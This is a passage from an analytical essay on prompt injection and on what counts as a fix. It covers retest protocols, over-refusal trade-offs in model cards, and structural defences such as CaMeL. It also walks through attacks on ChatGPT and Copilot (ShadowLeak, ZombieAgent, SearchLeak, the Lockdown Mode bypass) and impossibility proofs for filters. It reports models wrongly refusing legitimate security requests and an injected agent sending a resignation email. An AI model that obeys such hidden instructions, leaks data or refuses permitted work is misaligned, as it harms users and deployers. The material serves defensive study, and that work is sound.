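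Faults in the test software can be just as damaging. The September card reports that Gray Swan found an error in tests for earlier cards. Runs labelled "without thinking" had used extended reasoning before the answer because a default setting had changed. Reading a few dozen full transcripts, including some that the judge marked as clean, is tedious but is the most likely way to catch such errors.

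### Legitimate requests that the fix refuses

A vendor can bring any attack success rate to zero by making the model refuse everything. Rando and colleagues make this point about safety research in general, and it applies to every retest that measures only how often attacks succeed.

Real trade-offs are smaller and easier to miss. In the September card, Anthropic gave several models 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate ones, ten times each, in its coding product. Many of the legitimate requests sounded alarming, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. Sonnet 5 refused 90.7% of the malicious requests and helped with 96.9% of the legitimate ones. Opus 5 refused 83.6% and helped with 99.7%. A team that saw only the refusal rates for malicious requests would prefer Sonnet 5, and its security staff would then find the model unhelpful about ten times as often as Opus 5. Anthropic also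 found that Sonnet 5 was much better than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, at refusing malicious coding requests but wrongly refused legitimate ones more often.

These tests concern requests from users, not hidden instructions, but filters against prompt injection can make the same kind of mistake. Attacks are normally rare, so even a filter with a small error rate can block more honest material than attacks. If the recruiter receives 10,000 CVs, ten of them doctored, a filter that exactly meets both of cph-sec's targets will stop nine or ten of the doctored CVs and reject about 100 honest ones. The recruiter may never find out why those candidates are missing.

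Anthropic sometimes openly accepts that its safety filters will block harmless uses. It writes that the filters on Fable 5.1 will continue to block some because it chose a wide margin while it improves the filters. A vendor can defend that choice only if it has counted the refusals.

### A retest protocol

The following steps apply these points to the doctored CV. The numbers are examples for a limit of 1% on the reported payload, and a more dangerous flaw would need stricter ones.

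1. Before the vendor builds the fix, the parties write down what counts as a success (the model approves a candidate who doesn't qualify), who or what judges it, the limit, the number of runs and how many successes they will tolerate. They record the exact version of the model, the system prompt and the filters.

2. The tester runs the original payload 299 times on the patched system, each time in a new session with normal sampling. In the same period the tester runs it at least 50 times on the unpatched system. The successes on the old version confirm that the attack still reaches the model, and they also provide real examples for checking the judge.

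3. Someone who hasn't seen the fix writes at least 59 variants that differ in approach as well as wording: other languages, a fake note from the hiring manager, text in an image. The tester runs each five times and counts a variant as working if it succeeds once. If none works, the 95% bound on the share of such variants that would succeed within five tries is 5%.

4. Someone who does know how the fix works then tries to defeat it, with a fixed budget of hours and attempts. This search doesn't produce a bound, so the report should give the budget. If it finds a working payload, the tester measures that payload's rate on fresh runs. The runs from the search would exaggerate it, because the attacker picked the payload for having done well in them.

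5. The tester gives both versions the same few hundred honest CVs, including some that mention hidden instructions for innocent reasons, and counts wrong refusals and wrong scores. With no wrong refusals in 299 CVs, the bound is 1%, just as for attacks.

6. The test stops at the agreed number of runs. If the fix fails, the vendor may change it and start again, but the report must count every round. Take a limit of 5%, a test of 59 clean runs and an attack that really does succeed 5% of the time. One round passes it 4.8% of the time, but if the vendor makes five useless changes and tests each one, the chance that at least one passes is 22%. New rounds should also use new variants, because engineers will have tuned the fix to the old ones.

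7. The published result states the counts, the versions and the bound, and it keeps the reported payload apart from everything else.

For the CV, the vendor might report: "The reported file succeeded in 8 of 50 runs on the old version and in 0 of 299 on the new one, so its success rate is now below 1% with 95% confidence. None of 59 variants succeeded in five tries each. In two days, a tester who knew the fix found a different file that succeeds in about 3% of runs, and we have opened a new report for it. The old version wrongly rejected 2 of 300 honest CVs and the new one rejected 5." The vendor can close the original report on that evidence, and a customer can see what remains open.

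Reporting a result without its counts can lead to claims stronger than the test supports. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, the biggest security flaw* based its headline on a result in the July card that no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios with safeguards on. Zero out of 129 gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the share of similar scenarios in which an attacker would succeed within the ten tries that Anthropic allowed. The older Opus 4.8, with the same safeguards, failed in one of the 129 scenarios, a difference well within chance. According to Anthropic's September card, testers first developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, so the bound doesn't cover attacks that someone might write for Opus 5.

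## The view that only a design change counts as a fix

Some security specialists wouldn't call a flaw fixed even after a test like that one, in which no attack succeeded across 129 scenarios. They count only a structural control as a fix, because it holds whatever the model outputs. They regard further training and better filters as mitigation.

Their main argument is that attackers can test many payloads and use only the ones that work. Suppose a filter stops 99% of different payloads. An attacker with an ordinary account on the same product can try 300 of them in private, with a 95% chance of finding at least one that gets through. If that payload works reliably, the attacker can send it to every other customer, and the filter's 99% success rate won't protect them.

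Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that "in application security 99% is a failing grade". He argues that if defences against SQL injection failed 1% of the time, attackers would break in almost immediately. He also objects to adding a second model to detect attacks, because that model is also probabilistic.

The comparison with SQL is a little unfair, since language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query. People who hold the strict view respond by assuming that the injection will succeed and restricting what the model can do afterwards. Data theft requires three things, which Willison (2026) calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. If a vendor removes any one of them, the theft fails even when the hidden text controls the model completely.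 He thinks the ability to send data out is by far the easiest to restrict without making the product much less useful.

### CaMeL on one email task

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an assistant's work between two models. A privileged model can use tools, such as one for sending email, but never receives text from strangers. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools.

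In Willison's example, a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python that fetches the latest email, has the quarantined model pick out Bob's address, and sends the reminder there.

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches tags, which CaMeL calls capabilities, to record where the text came from and who may read it.

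3. The quarantined model reads the email. Suppose a hidden line tells it to forward the user's whole inbox to a stranger. The model may well obey, but it can't forward anything. The interpreter accepts only an email address from it, so the worst it can do is return the wrong one.

4. The interpreter stores the address without showing it to the privileged model. Because the address came from the email, it inherits the email's tags and counts as untrusted.

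5. Before sending, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that allows or denies the action. Here the policy allows email only to trusted recipients. If the user's settings already list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the software can ask the user to approve it.

Willison's original design had the two models but not the tags. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that, without the tags, hidden text could replace Bob's address with the attacker's, so the assistant would follow a sound plan but send a document to the wrong person.

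### The guarantee and its price

The CaMeL paper claims "strong guarantees against unintended actions and data exfiltration". In the email task, the privileged model writes the plan before either model reads the email, so the hidden line can't add a step. If the plan has a branch that depends on the email, hidden text may influence which branch runs, but the privileged model wrote both. A value from the email reaches a tool only if the policy allows it. The plan and the policy stay the same even if an attacker controls everything the quarantined model outputs.

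The guarantee depends on the policies. If a company's policy trusts everyone in its address book, hidden text can still send Bob's reminder to the wrong colleague. Debenedetti and colleagues list the need to write and maintain these policies among the reasons they don't consider prompt injection solved. They also mention user fatigue, since people who see too many approval requests start approving all of them. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through security policies himself.

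CaMeL also makes the assistant less capable. In the revised version of the paper, it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. Some tasks don't fit the design at all. *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection* gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to do whatever a certain person's emails request. Many people would want an assistant to do this, but the privileged model can't plan it because the instructions are in text that it isn't allowed to read. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper in which researchers at IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere openly accept the same trade-off. Their designs gain security by preventing agents from taking on arbitrary tasks.

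Another drawback is that CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the tool, so a long task can fail at its last step. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, added a check that runs before any tool does. Their software converts the plan into a finite-state machine, a map of the points the program can reach and the steps between them. It labels each point with the tools called so far and the origin of each value. A value made from several others takes the least trusted label among them. A model checker, a program that searches such maps exhaustively, then tests rules like this one:

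`AG(call_send_money → ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))`

`AG` means "at every point on every path". The rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount came from untrusted text. If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path and the privileged model can repair its plan. The map allows for any number of passes through a loop, so the check won't miss a violation when a loop runs longer than expected, but it may reject a safe plan. The check can't tell whether the user trusts the address in the email, because the software hasn't fetched the email yet. CaMeL still has to check that when the program runs.

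*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) is more sceptical about analysing these plans in advance, arguing that Python's flexibility, such as leaving a variable's type open until the program runs, prevents strong guarantees about where information flows. That objection applies only partly to the work of Nikolaou and colleagues, who rely on CaMeL's interpreter to reject awkward constructs such as arbitrary `while` loops.

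### Checking a control without sampling the model

To verify a structural control, the parties first need a property, a statement about the software that is either true or false. For the recruiter's software, a usable property would be "While processing a CV, the software sends nothing outside the company." A statement such as "The product resists prompt injection" is too vague to check.

A reviewer then lists every route by which the software could send data. The obvious one is the function that emails invitations, but the browser might also fetch an image from another site, or an error report might go to a supplier. For each route, the reviewer reads the code to confirm that it blocks the traffic or limits it to approved destinations. Completing the list is the hard part, and any route missing from it goes unchecked.

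Next, the tester replaces the model with a script that returns whatever the tester writes. The script can return a command to invite a candidate, or an image link with another candidate's details in the address. The tester watches the network log to see whether anything leaves. This test doesn't depend on how often a real payload would get the real model to produce those outputs, so the tester doesn't need 299 runs. The developers can keep the script as a regression test and run it after every code change.

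Code review and testing can still miss bugs, as they do in any software. Three failures in ChatGPT and Copilot show the kinds of bugs they miss.

### OpenAI's two rules about links

In June 2025 the security firm Radware reported ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, an agent that compiles reports from websites, documents and the user's email. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's Deep Research mode let attackers steal Gmail data* explains that hidden text in one email got the agent to collect personal data from another email, add it to a web address on the attacker's server, and open that address, which sent the data to the attacker. The researchers said the core weakness was the agent's ability to run tools, not the model.

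OpenAI patched the flaw in early August, and Radware, in *ShadowLeak* (2025), described it as "confirmed and fixed". *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a press article from January 2026, reports that under the new rule ChatGPT would open web addresses only exactly as it had received them. The agent could therefore no longer add a customer's name to a link.

Radware (2026) then announced ZombieAgent, which got data out without breaking that rule. The hidden text supplied a set of complete addresses, and the agent leaked data by choosing which ones to open, much as a person can spell a word by pointing at letters on a card. OpenAI patched this in December 2025, according to OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026). Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* describes a second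 rule that stops the agent from opening links from emails unless they appear in a well-known public index. An attacker's newly made addresses normally wouldn't appear there, but the rule's effectiveness now depends on how hard it is to get a page into the index.

"Refuse" could describe either code or trained behaviour. If OpenAI only trained the model not to change addresses, the first rule wasn't a structural control. Either way, the rule only ensured that the agent added nothing to links, whereas OpenAI needed to ensure that no private data left through them. A reviewer could have found this gap without testing the agent, by asking what an agent that followed the rule could still communicate.

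### SearchLeak and the late safeguard

Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search had a safeguard meant to clean the model's output before it could do harm in the user's browser. In June 2026 the security firm Varonis disclosed an attack that bypassed it. Copilot displays an answer as the model produces it, and the browser sent a request to another server before the cleaning took effect.

That was the second of three weaknesses in the chain that Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes. The attack began with a link to Microsoft's own site. The link contained text that Copilot treated as a prompt, so the victim only had to click. In the last step, a Bing service fetched an address on the attacker's behalf, so Microsoft's own server carried the data out, according to Particle.news' *SearchLeak Turns Microsoft 365 Copilot Into One-Click Data Exfiltration Tool*. The chain could expose emails, calendar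 entries and login codes. The Next Web reported that Microsoft assigned the chain CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June and rated it critical.

A tester who inspected only the finished answer would have found it clean. To test the safeguard properly, they would have the substitute script send a forbidden element first and the rest of the answer very slowly, then check whether the browser had contacted anyone before the answer finished. A failed replay of the whole attack after a fix would not show that all three weaknesses had been repaired, because repairing any one of them would break the chain. The other two could still be used in a different chain, so each weakness needs its own test.

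### The way round Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits how data can leave ChatGPT, comes closest to meeting the strict view's standard. OpenAI announced it for enterprise customers in February 2026 and, according to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, began extending it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, explains that it restricts web browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off Deep Research, the agent mode and file downloads. Willison welcomed it because its mechanisms appeared to be deterministic, with no AI system deciding what to let through.

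Check Point, a security firm, found a way to extract users' chats through a feature that had little to do with the model: the working preview of a web page that ChatGPT can show inside a conversation. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) explains that OpenAI ran these previews in a sandbox, where they couldn't contact outside servers without the user's consent. OpenAI intercepted the page's attempts to open new windows, but the sandbox itself still permitted them. Check Point reached an unmodified copy of the window-opening function and used it to open a window that wasn't subject to the restrictions. In the older desktop application, the victim didn't need to click anything in the preview and only had to chat with a customised version of ChatGPT that the attacker had prepared.

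Intercepting the function was the same kind of mistake as banning the apostrophe in the library's search form, because it blocked one use of a permission that OpenAI should have removed. OpenAI made that change on 18 September. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* reports that the company withdrew the two sandbox permissions responsible, and that Check Point repeated its test and confirmed that the technique no longer worked. Without those permissions, the technique fails even if a page finds another copy of the function.

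That repair doesn't cover every fault in the preview. Shortly before Check Point's disclosure, Parameter Labs had described an attack in which a shared ChatGPT link could take over a person's account once they clicked the preview. Check Point told The Hacker News that the two were different vulnerabilities in the same component. In March, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) had described another overlooked way for data to leave, a path to the internet from the supposedly isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. A reviewer's list of such routes can go out of date each time the product gains a feature.

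Anyone who claims that Lockdown Mode fixes a flaw also has to say which settings the claim covers. Users can switch the mode off for a single chat, it doesn't affect network access in Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), and in company workspaces it leaves some apps connected unless an administrator removes them. Willison pointed out that the mode's existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't protect robustly against a determined data thief. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the mode "is not meant for everyone", so most customers will presumably go without it.

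### Gaps that an engineer can point to

Researchers got data out of ChatGPT and Copilot despite the structural controls in all three cases, but each failure had a cause that an engineer can identify, change and write a test for, so that the test fails if the cause comes back. The link rule left the agent a choice of addresses, Copilot displayed its output too early, and the preview had permissions it didn't need. When a second prompt worked in Copilot for Word, nobody could tell which part of the model had let it through. This difference is one answer to a sceptic who says that structural controls have no better claim to the word "fixed" than filters do. The cases can't show how often such controls hold, because researchers went looking for failures and published the ones they found.

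ZombieAgent does closely resemble that second prompt, since in both cases an attacker got round a fix with a modest change. The cases differ in how much searching remains, because a reviewer can list the ways out of a program, with effort and some risk of missing one, but not all the ways to word a request. This seems to me the best reason to reserve "fixed" for structural controls, provided the vendor also states the property and the settings under which it holds.

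### Wrong answers

Limiting where an AI system can send data doesn't affect whether its answers are right. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that, with Lockdown Mode on, an instruction hidden in an uploaded file can still make ChatGPT answer incorrectly. When Copilot for Word halved the figures in a report, the damage didn't require any data to leave the company.

CaMeL has the same limit. Suppose the user had asked the assistant to summarise the email and send the summary to Bob. Hidden text in the email could make the quarantined model write that the meeting was off. The policy would still allow the interpreter to send the false summary, because Bob is the recipient the user chose.

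Developers can write code to check for some kinds of wrong answer. A drafting tool could use ordinary code to copy figures from the source and reject any draft in which they differ. That would catch halved figures, and a tester could confirm it with the substitute script. The check works because each figure has a correct value to compare against, but there is no such value for the score a CV deserves or for what a fair summary should emphasise.

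If only a design change counts as a fix, a report that hidden text raises a CV's score stays open as long as a model scores CVs from strangers. This view is consistent, but it gives the vendor no way to record progress. If further training cuts the attack's success rate from 15% to below 1%, the recruiter is much better off, but the report is still marked "not fixed".

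## The view that such flaws are managed and never closed

People in the fourth group would also leave the CV report open, but they wouldn't blame the vendor for that. They treat prompt injection as a shop treats theft, as a risk to measure and reduce for as long as the business runs. Under this view, a lower attack success rate counts as a smaller risk, so the vendor can record progress, but it can't announce that the flaw is gone. David C, OpenAI and the security researcher Michael Bargury all hold versions of this view, for different reasons.

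### David C's argument from architecture

David C bases this view on the fact that a language model, unlike a database, doesn't distinguish commands from data. A vendor that trains the model to put the recruiter's instructions first, or marks the CV as data, is imposing that distinction on a technology that doesn't make it.

David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". With these models, developers can only make an attack less likely and limit what the model can do once it is confused.

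He wants the people who own the risk to know that no product will remove it, and warns them about sellers who claim to "stop" prompt injection. He also advises developers to log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get a payload right, and the failures may reveal the attack early.

David C thinks there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection, which is a weaker claim than "never closed." His argument is about current models, so it might not hold for a model built differently.

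### OpenAI's comparison with scams

OpenAI's December 2025 post *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* says that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Atlas is a web browser with an agent that clicks and types for the user. To be useful, the agent has to read emails, shared documents and web pages that strangers wrote and act on some of what it reads, and people who do the same are sometimes fooled.

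OpenAI describes an attack that its own automated attacker found. The attacker put an email with hidden instructions in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist this attack.

Banks don't expect to end fraud, but they work to make it rarer and harder to commit. OpenAI similarly aims to keep making attacks harder. The comparison is imperfect because someone attacking a shared model can practice on an exact copy of it, which a fraudster can't do with a victim.

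OpenAI also says in the post that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". Two months later it announced Lockdown Mode, which comes closer to such a guarantee by switching features off. Some of the risk that OpenAI calls unsolvable therefore comes from features it has chosen to keep, and customers should know which part that is.

### Bargury's argument about disclosure

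In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, a blog post from April 2025, Bargury objects to vendors asking researchers to report each working prompt privately. He argues that blocking one prompt does little for users because somebody will find another, often on the same day, and that the word "fixed" then creates "an illusion of security". Måløy's experience with Copilot for Word a year later fits this description well, since he found a second working prompt on the day he confirmed that the first had stopped working.

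Bargury thinks a successful injection demonstrates a trade-off the vendor chose. An agent that can do more for its user can also do more for an attacker who takes control of it, and customers can't judge that trade-off if researchers keep the demonstrations private. He would treat injections like malware. When researchers find a new virus, they publish its hash so that everyone can block it, rather than privately reporting it to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows, and nobody considers malware fixed because one hash is blocked.

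The malware comparison has a practical problem. A hash helps defenders recognise a copied file without spreading the virus. A payload written in plain language is so easy to reword that its hash is nearly useless, so researchers would have to publish the text itself, and attackers could copy it. A few days' private notice lets the vendor block that text first. Måløy's compromise is to publish the mechanism but not the full payload, which gives customers most of the information Bargury wants them to have.

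Bargury reserves private disclosure for flaws that a vendor can fix, and he thinks such reports should concern the agent's architecture rather than a single prompt.

### An earlier flaw without a fix

Security researchers had already seen a similar flaw in image classifiers, which subtle noise patterns can fool. They call the altered images adversarial examples. *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 review by Biggio and Roli, already covered ten years of this research.

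In March 2020 CERT/CC published VU#425163, a vulnerability note that covers neural network classifiers trained by gradient descent, rather than a single product. Gradient descent is the usual method of adjusting a model's weights step by step to reduce its errors. CERT/CC attributes the vulnerability to the algorithm itself. An attacker who can interact with such a classifier and knows something about its data or training can eventually find an input that fools it. In the cases known to CERT/CC, this took from a few seconds to a few weeks of ordinary computing time. The note's examples include spectacle frames that fool facial recognition and stickers on a closed test road that made a Tesla change lanes.

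Under the heading "Solution", CERT/CC says it doesn't know of a specific practical one. It recommends training the model on manipulated inputs, testing it against known attacks, and placing other protections around it. The training makes attacks much harder but doesn't guarantee that they fail. Two other proposed defences, cleaning up the input beforehand and hiding the gradients that attackers use, don't work against an attacker who knows about them.

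The note was last updated on 4 June 2020. It lists no vendors, because the information is generic, and its severity score is 0 because the fields are blank. The technical advice is good, but it isn't directed at anyone in particular, and a customer can't use the note to find out whether a given product is any better protected than it was in 2020. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021), which shares three authors with the note, examines what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers like any others.

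### Vassilev's incompleteness proof

Some researchers have tried to prove that defences must fail. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, has received the most official attention. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) applies Gödel's incompleteness theorem to guardrails (the rules, filters and other checks that decide which prompts an AI system may act on). The peer-reviewed magazine IEEE Security & Privacy published the article in May 2026. In June, NIST announced that the proof shows there will always be some prompt that gets an AI system to disregard its rules. The article is one scientist's research and isn't a NIST standard.

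Gödel showed in 1931 that a fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's later form of the theorem, which concerns the length of computer programs. He assumes unlimited prompt length and computing power. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, since anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding a harmless sentence. A checker accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. The theorem is that every checker will fail to accept some true statement, whatever proof comes with it.

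The proof has four steps.

1. Choose a large number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts.

2. Write a program that goes through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs. It outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of that statement.

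3. This program is short. The number n appears in it once and takes up about log₂ n bits, which is 20 bits when n is a million. The rest of the program has a fixed length, so for a large enough n the whole program is shorter than n bits.

4. If the program ever output a prompt, a program shorter than n bits would have produced that prompt, and the statement that the checker had accepted would be false. The checker accepts only true statements, so the program never outputs anything. The statement is true of infinitely many prompts, and the checker can't confirm it for any of them.

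Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this doesn't follow. The unprovable statement is about how long a program has to be to print a prompt x, not about whether x is harmful. The proof even takes x from the set of prompts the policy blocks. A guardrail that refused every prompt would satisfy the theorem, and no prompt could get past it.

He also argues informally that people can hide a harmful request in endless ways, while any set of rules is finite. This is plausible and close to David C's reason for distrusting lists of forbidden phrases. But the argument doesn't need Gödel's work, and its strength depends on how well real filters handle new wordings.

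Vassilev offers a second version of the theorem for real systems, which limit the length of prompts. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a large enough table could in principle list the right verdict for each one. He correctly points out that no organisation could test them all, but that is a limit on resources rather than on what can be proved.

His practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. He wants vendors to keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against what they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make a new attack cost more than attackers can spend. He also says the proof gives attackers no method for finding new attacks.

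### Ball and colleagues on filters

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a result about whether a filter outside the model can always catch prompts that lead to harmful output. The result assumes that the filter lets ordinary prompts through, that there are many different ordinary prompts, and that the filter runs much faster than the model. The speed assumption makes sense because a vendor with an equally powerful model that it trusted could use that model instead.

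The proof also relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computing to solve that extra processors can't speed up. Under these conditions, for any varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a way of generating harmful prompts for it that no filter much faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones.

The method hides a message in arbitrary word choices. Suppose a program writes polite emails and flips a coin to choose between "Hi" and "Hello", then between "thanks" and "many thanks", and so on. An attacker can replace the coin flips with the bits of an encrypted request. Well-encrypted text looks random, so the email reads like any other. The bits also contain a time-lock puzzle whose solution is the decryption key. The model in the proof recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The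 filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the email from an ordinary one.

The puzzle is to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. If the starting number is 2 and n is 55, ten squarings give 16. Those squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, but someone who knows that 55 is 5 × 11 can replace that exponent with 24, its remainder after division by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40, and get the same answer. With a far larger n and an enormous number of squarings, the attacker, who chose the factors, can still use this shortcut, while everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

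Ball and colleagues build a model for their proof, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. They don't show that such prompts exist for ChatGPT or for the recruiter's software. They rule out a general method that would make any untrusted model safe by putting a fast filter in front of it, but they don't rule out a good filter for a particular model. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) omits these conditions.

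One defence of the contrived model is that artificial-looking flaws in cryptography have later led to real attacks. In 2016 someone stole over $60 million through a weakness in Ethereum contracts that specialists had regarded as a theoretical edge case. Such cases are a reason to keep looking for practical versions of the attack, but they aren't evidence that one exists.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that read the model's answers. Even a filter that runs for longer than the model can fail when the harm is hard to recognise, as in a business plan that quietly steers a company away from certain clients. *LLM Censorship* (2023) had already described a simpler problem, in which a user assembles a forbidden answer from several permitted ones. But Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Checking whether an email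 is going to an approved address is that kind of task, so their result does little to weaken the case for structural controls.

### Theorems about rewritten prompts and shared representations

A wrapper is a defence that rewrites prompts before the model reads them. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove that no wrapper can do all three of the following: leave every safe prompt unchanged, make every result safe, and be continuous, meaning that similar prompts get similar rewrites. Suppose prompts lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and only those below 0.5 are safe. The wrapper must leave 0.49, 0.4999 and every other prompt below 0.5 unchanged. Continuity then forces it to leave 0.5 unchanged too, so that result is not safe.

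In this basic version, the prompt that must get through is borderline, and Bhatt and colleagues need further conditions to show that clearly unsafe prompts also survive. They say the theorem doesn't cover several defences, including blocklists, output filters, further training and changes to the model's architecture, which together make up most of what vendors do. For a finite set of prompts, they show that a complete defence must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one. A filter that returns the same refusal for every attack already does this, and it seems harmless.

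Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put something close to David C's argument into mathematics. A model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and "approve" gets the same embedding whether the recruiter or the candidate wrote it. Suppose someone has to guess the source of a piece of text from its representation alone, and each source is equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

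`½ × (1 − TV)`

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same representations equally often and 1 if their representations never overlap. If TV is 0.9, even the best guesser is wrong 5% of the time.

A model's later layers combine each token with the surrounding text, so the model doesn't have to judge a word in isolation. Pant and colleagues assume but don't prove that representations still overlap in those layers, which leaves much of the question open. They also argue that no finite amount of training can certify a model against infinitely many ways of encoding the same content. That shows the vendor can't guarantee that a fix will work, which is a weaker claim than saying some attack is certain to succeed.

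### Existence, difficulty and harm

A proof that some prompt gets past every filter wouldn't show that an attacker can find it. Every encrypted file has a key, and anyone who guessed it could read the contents. People still trust encryption because guessing a 128-bit key would take about 2¹²⁷ attempts on average. Prompt injection worries security teams because tests and incidents have shown that people do find working payloads, sometimes within a day.

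The proofs don't measure harm either. A hidden line that gets past every filter does far less damage in recruiting software that can only record a score than in software that can also send email. A vendor that wants to justify leaving a flaw open therefore needs to say how hard the attack is and how much damage it can do, not just that no defence is perfect.

### Ordinary software has flaws too

Vendors close reports on ordinary software every day, although all software contains undiscovered flaws. A vendor that closes such a report has removed a particular fault and expects to find different ones later. With prompt injection, however, the vendor already knows the weakness that the next reported attack will exploit. Vassilev adds that unknown flaws in conventional software have been hard to find and use, often requiring a government's resources, whereas attackers can search for prompts in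 ordinary language.

Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection with the buffer overflow, in which an attacker writes data into a program's memory and gets the computer to run it as code. Engineers needed about three decades to contain it. They introduced a check called StackGuard in 1998 and, in 2003, processors that block data from running as code. Programmers also gradually moved to languages that prevent the flaw. This history is a reason not to expect a quick fix for prompt injection, but it is also evidence against the claim that such flaws are never closed, since those languages eliminate the buffer overflow.

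SQL injection persisted for years after developers knew that parameterised queries could prevent it, and that knowledge didn't protect people whose data leaked in 2010. David C dates the flaw's peak to around that year and says it is now rare in websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. But when a tester finds SQL injection in a form today, the developers can fix the form and close the report permanently, which they can't do for the doctored CV.

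### "Never closed" as an excuse

A vendor can misuse this view to excuse flaws it could fix. Suppose a researcher reports that hidden text makes an assistant put private data in an image link, and that the user's browser sends the data out when it loads the image. The vendor could reply that prompt injection is an open problem for the whole industry and do nothing more. But it could stop the browser from loading images from unknown sites, whatever the model writes. Microsoft fixed a fault of this sort, the path traversal bug in Copilot, and OpenAI fixed another, the excess permissions in ChatGPT's page preview.

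People who hold this view don't recommend that reply. David C emphasizes limiting what the system can do more than keeping malicious text away from the model, and he doubts that a language model belongs in a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. The vendor should split such a report in two. It can close the part about the image link once ordinary code blocks that route and a tester has confirmed the fix. The part about the model obeying hidden text stays open, with a named owner and a current attack success rate. CERT/CC's 2020 note includes neither an owner nor a success rate, so it is a poor model for the open part.

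### Models that mark data separately

The architectural argument would be much weaker if someone built a model that kept instructions and data apart. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) takes a step toward this. Before the model reads a token, software labels it as instruction or data according to its source, then rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. As a result, "approve" in a CV is represented by different numbers from "approve" in the recruiter's instructions. An attacker can't forge the label by typing it, as they might with a tag in the text.

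The researchers tested models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and did not train them to resist attacks. Averaged across the models, the attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of instructions hidden in text, and from 45% to 36% on a harder one. Both are real improvements, but attacks on the harder benchmark still succeeded more than a third of the time. The rotation marks which tokens are data but does not force the model to treat them that way.

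Pant and colleagues exclude stricter designs from their theorem, such as a model with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, or one in which untrusted text can't influence certain computations at all. Nobody can rule out that such a model will one day be good enough to use. The claim that these flaws can't be closed in models as vendors build them now is therefore more defensible than the claim that they can never be closed.

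Fully separating instructions from data wouldn't end the problem either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can corrupt an agent's actions even when the agent follows no outside instruction, for example by supplying a false value that the agent passes to a tool. If a job candidate invents ten years of experience on a CV, that claim isn't an instruction, and the model has to read it to score the CV.

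## Whether stopping one attack stops its variants

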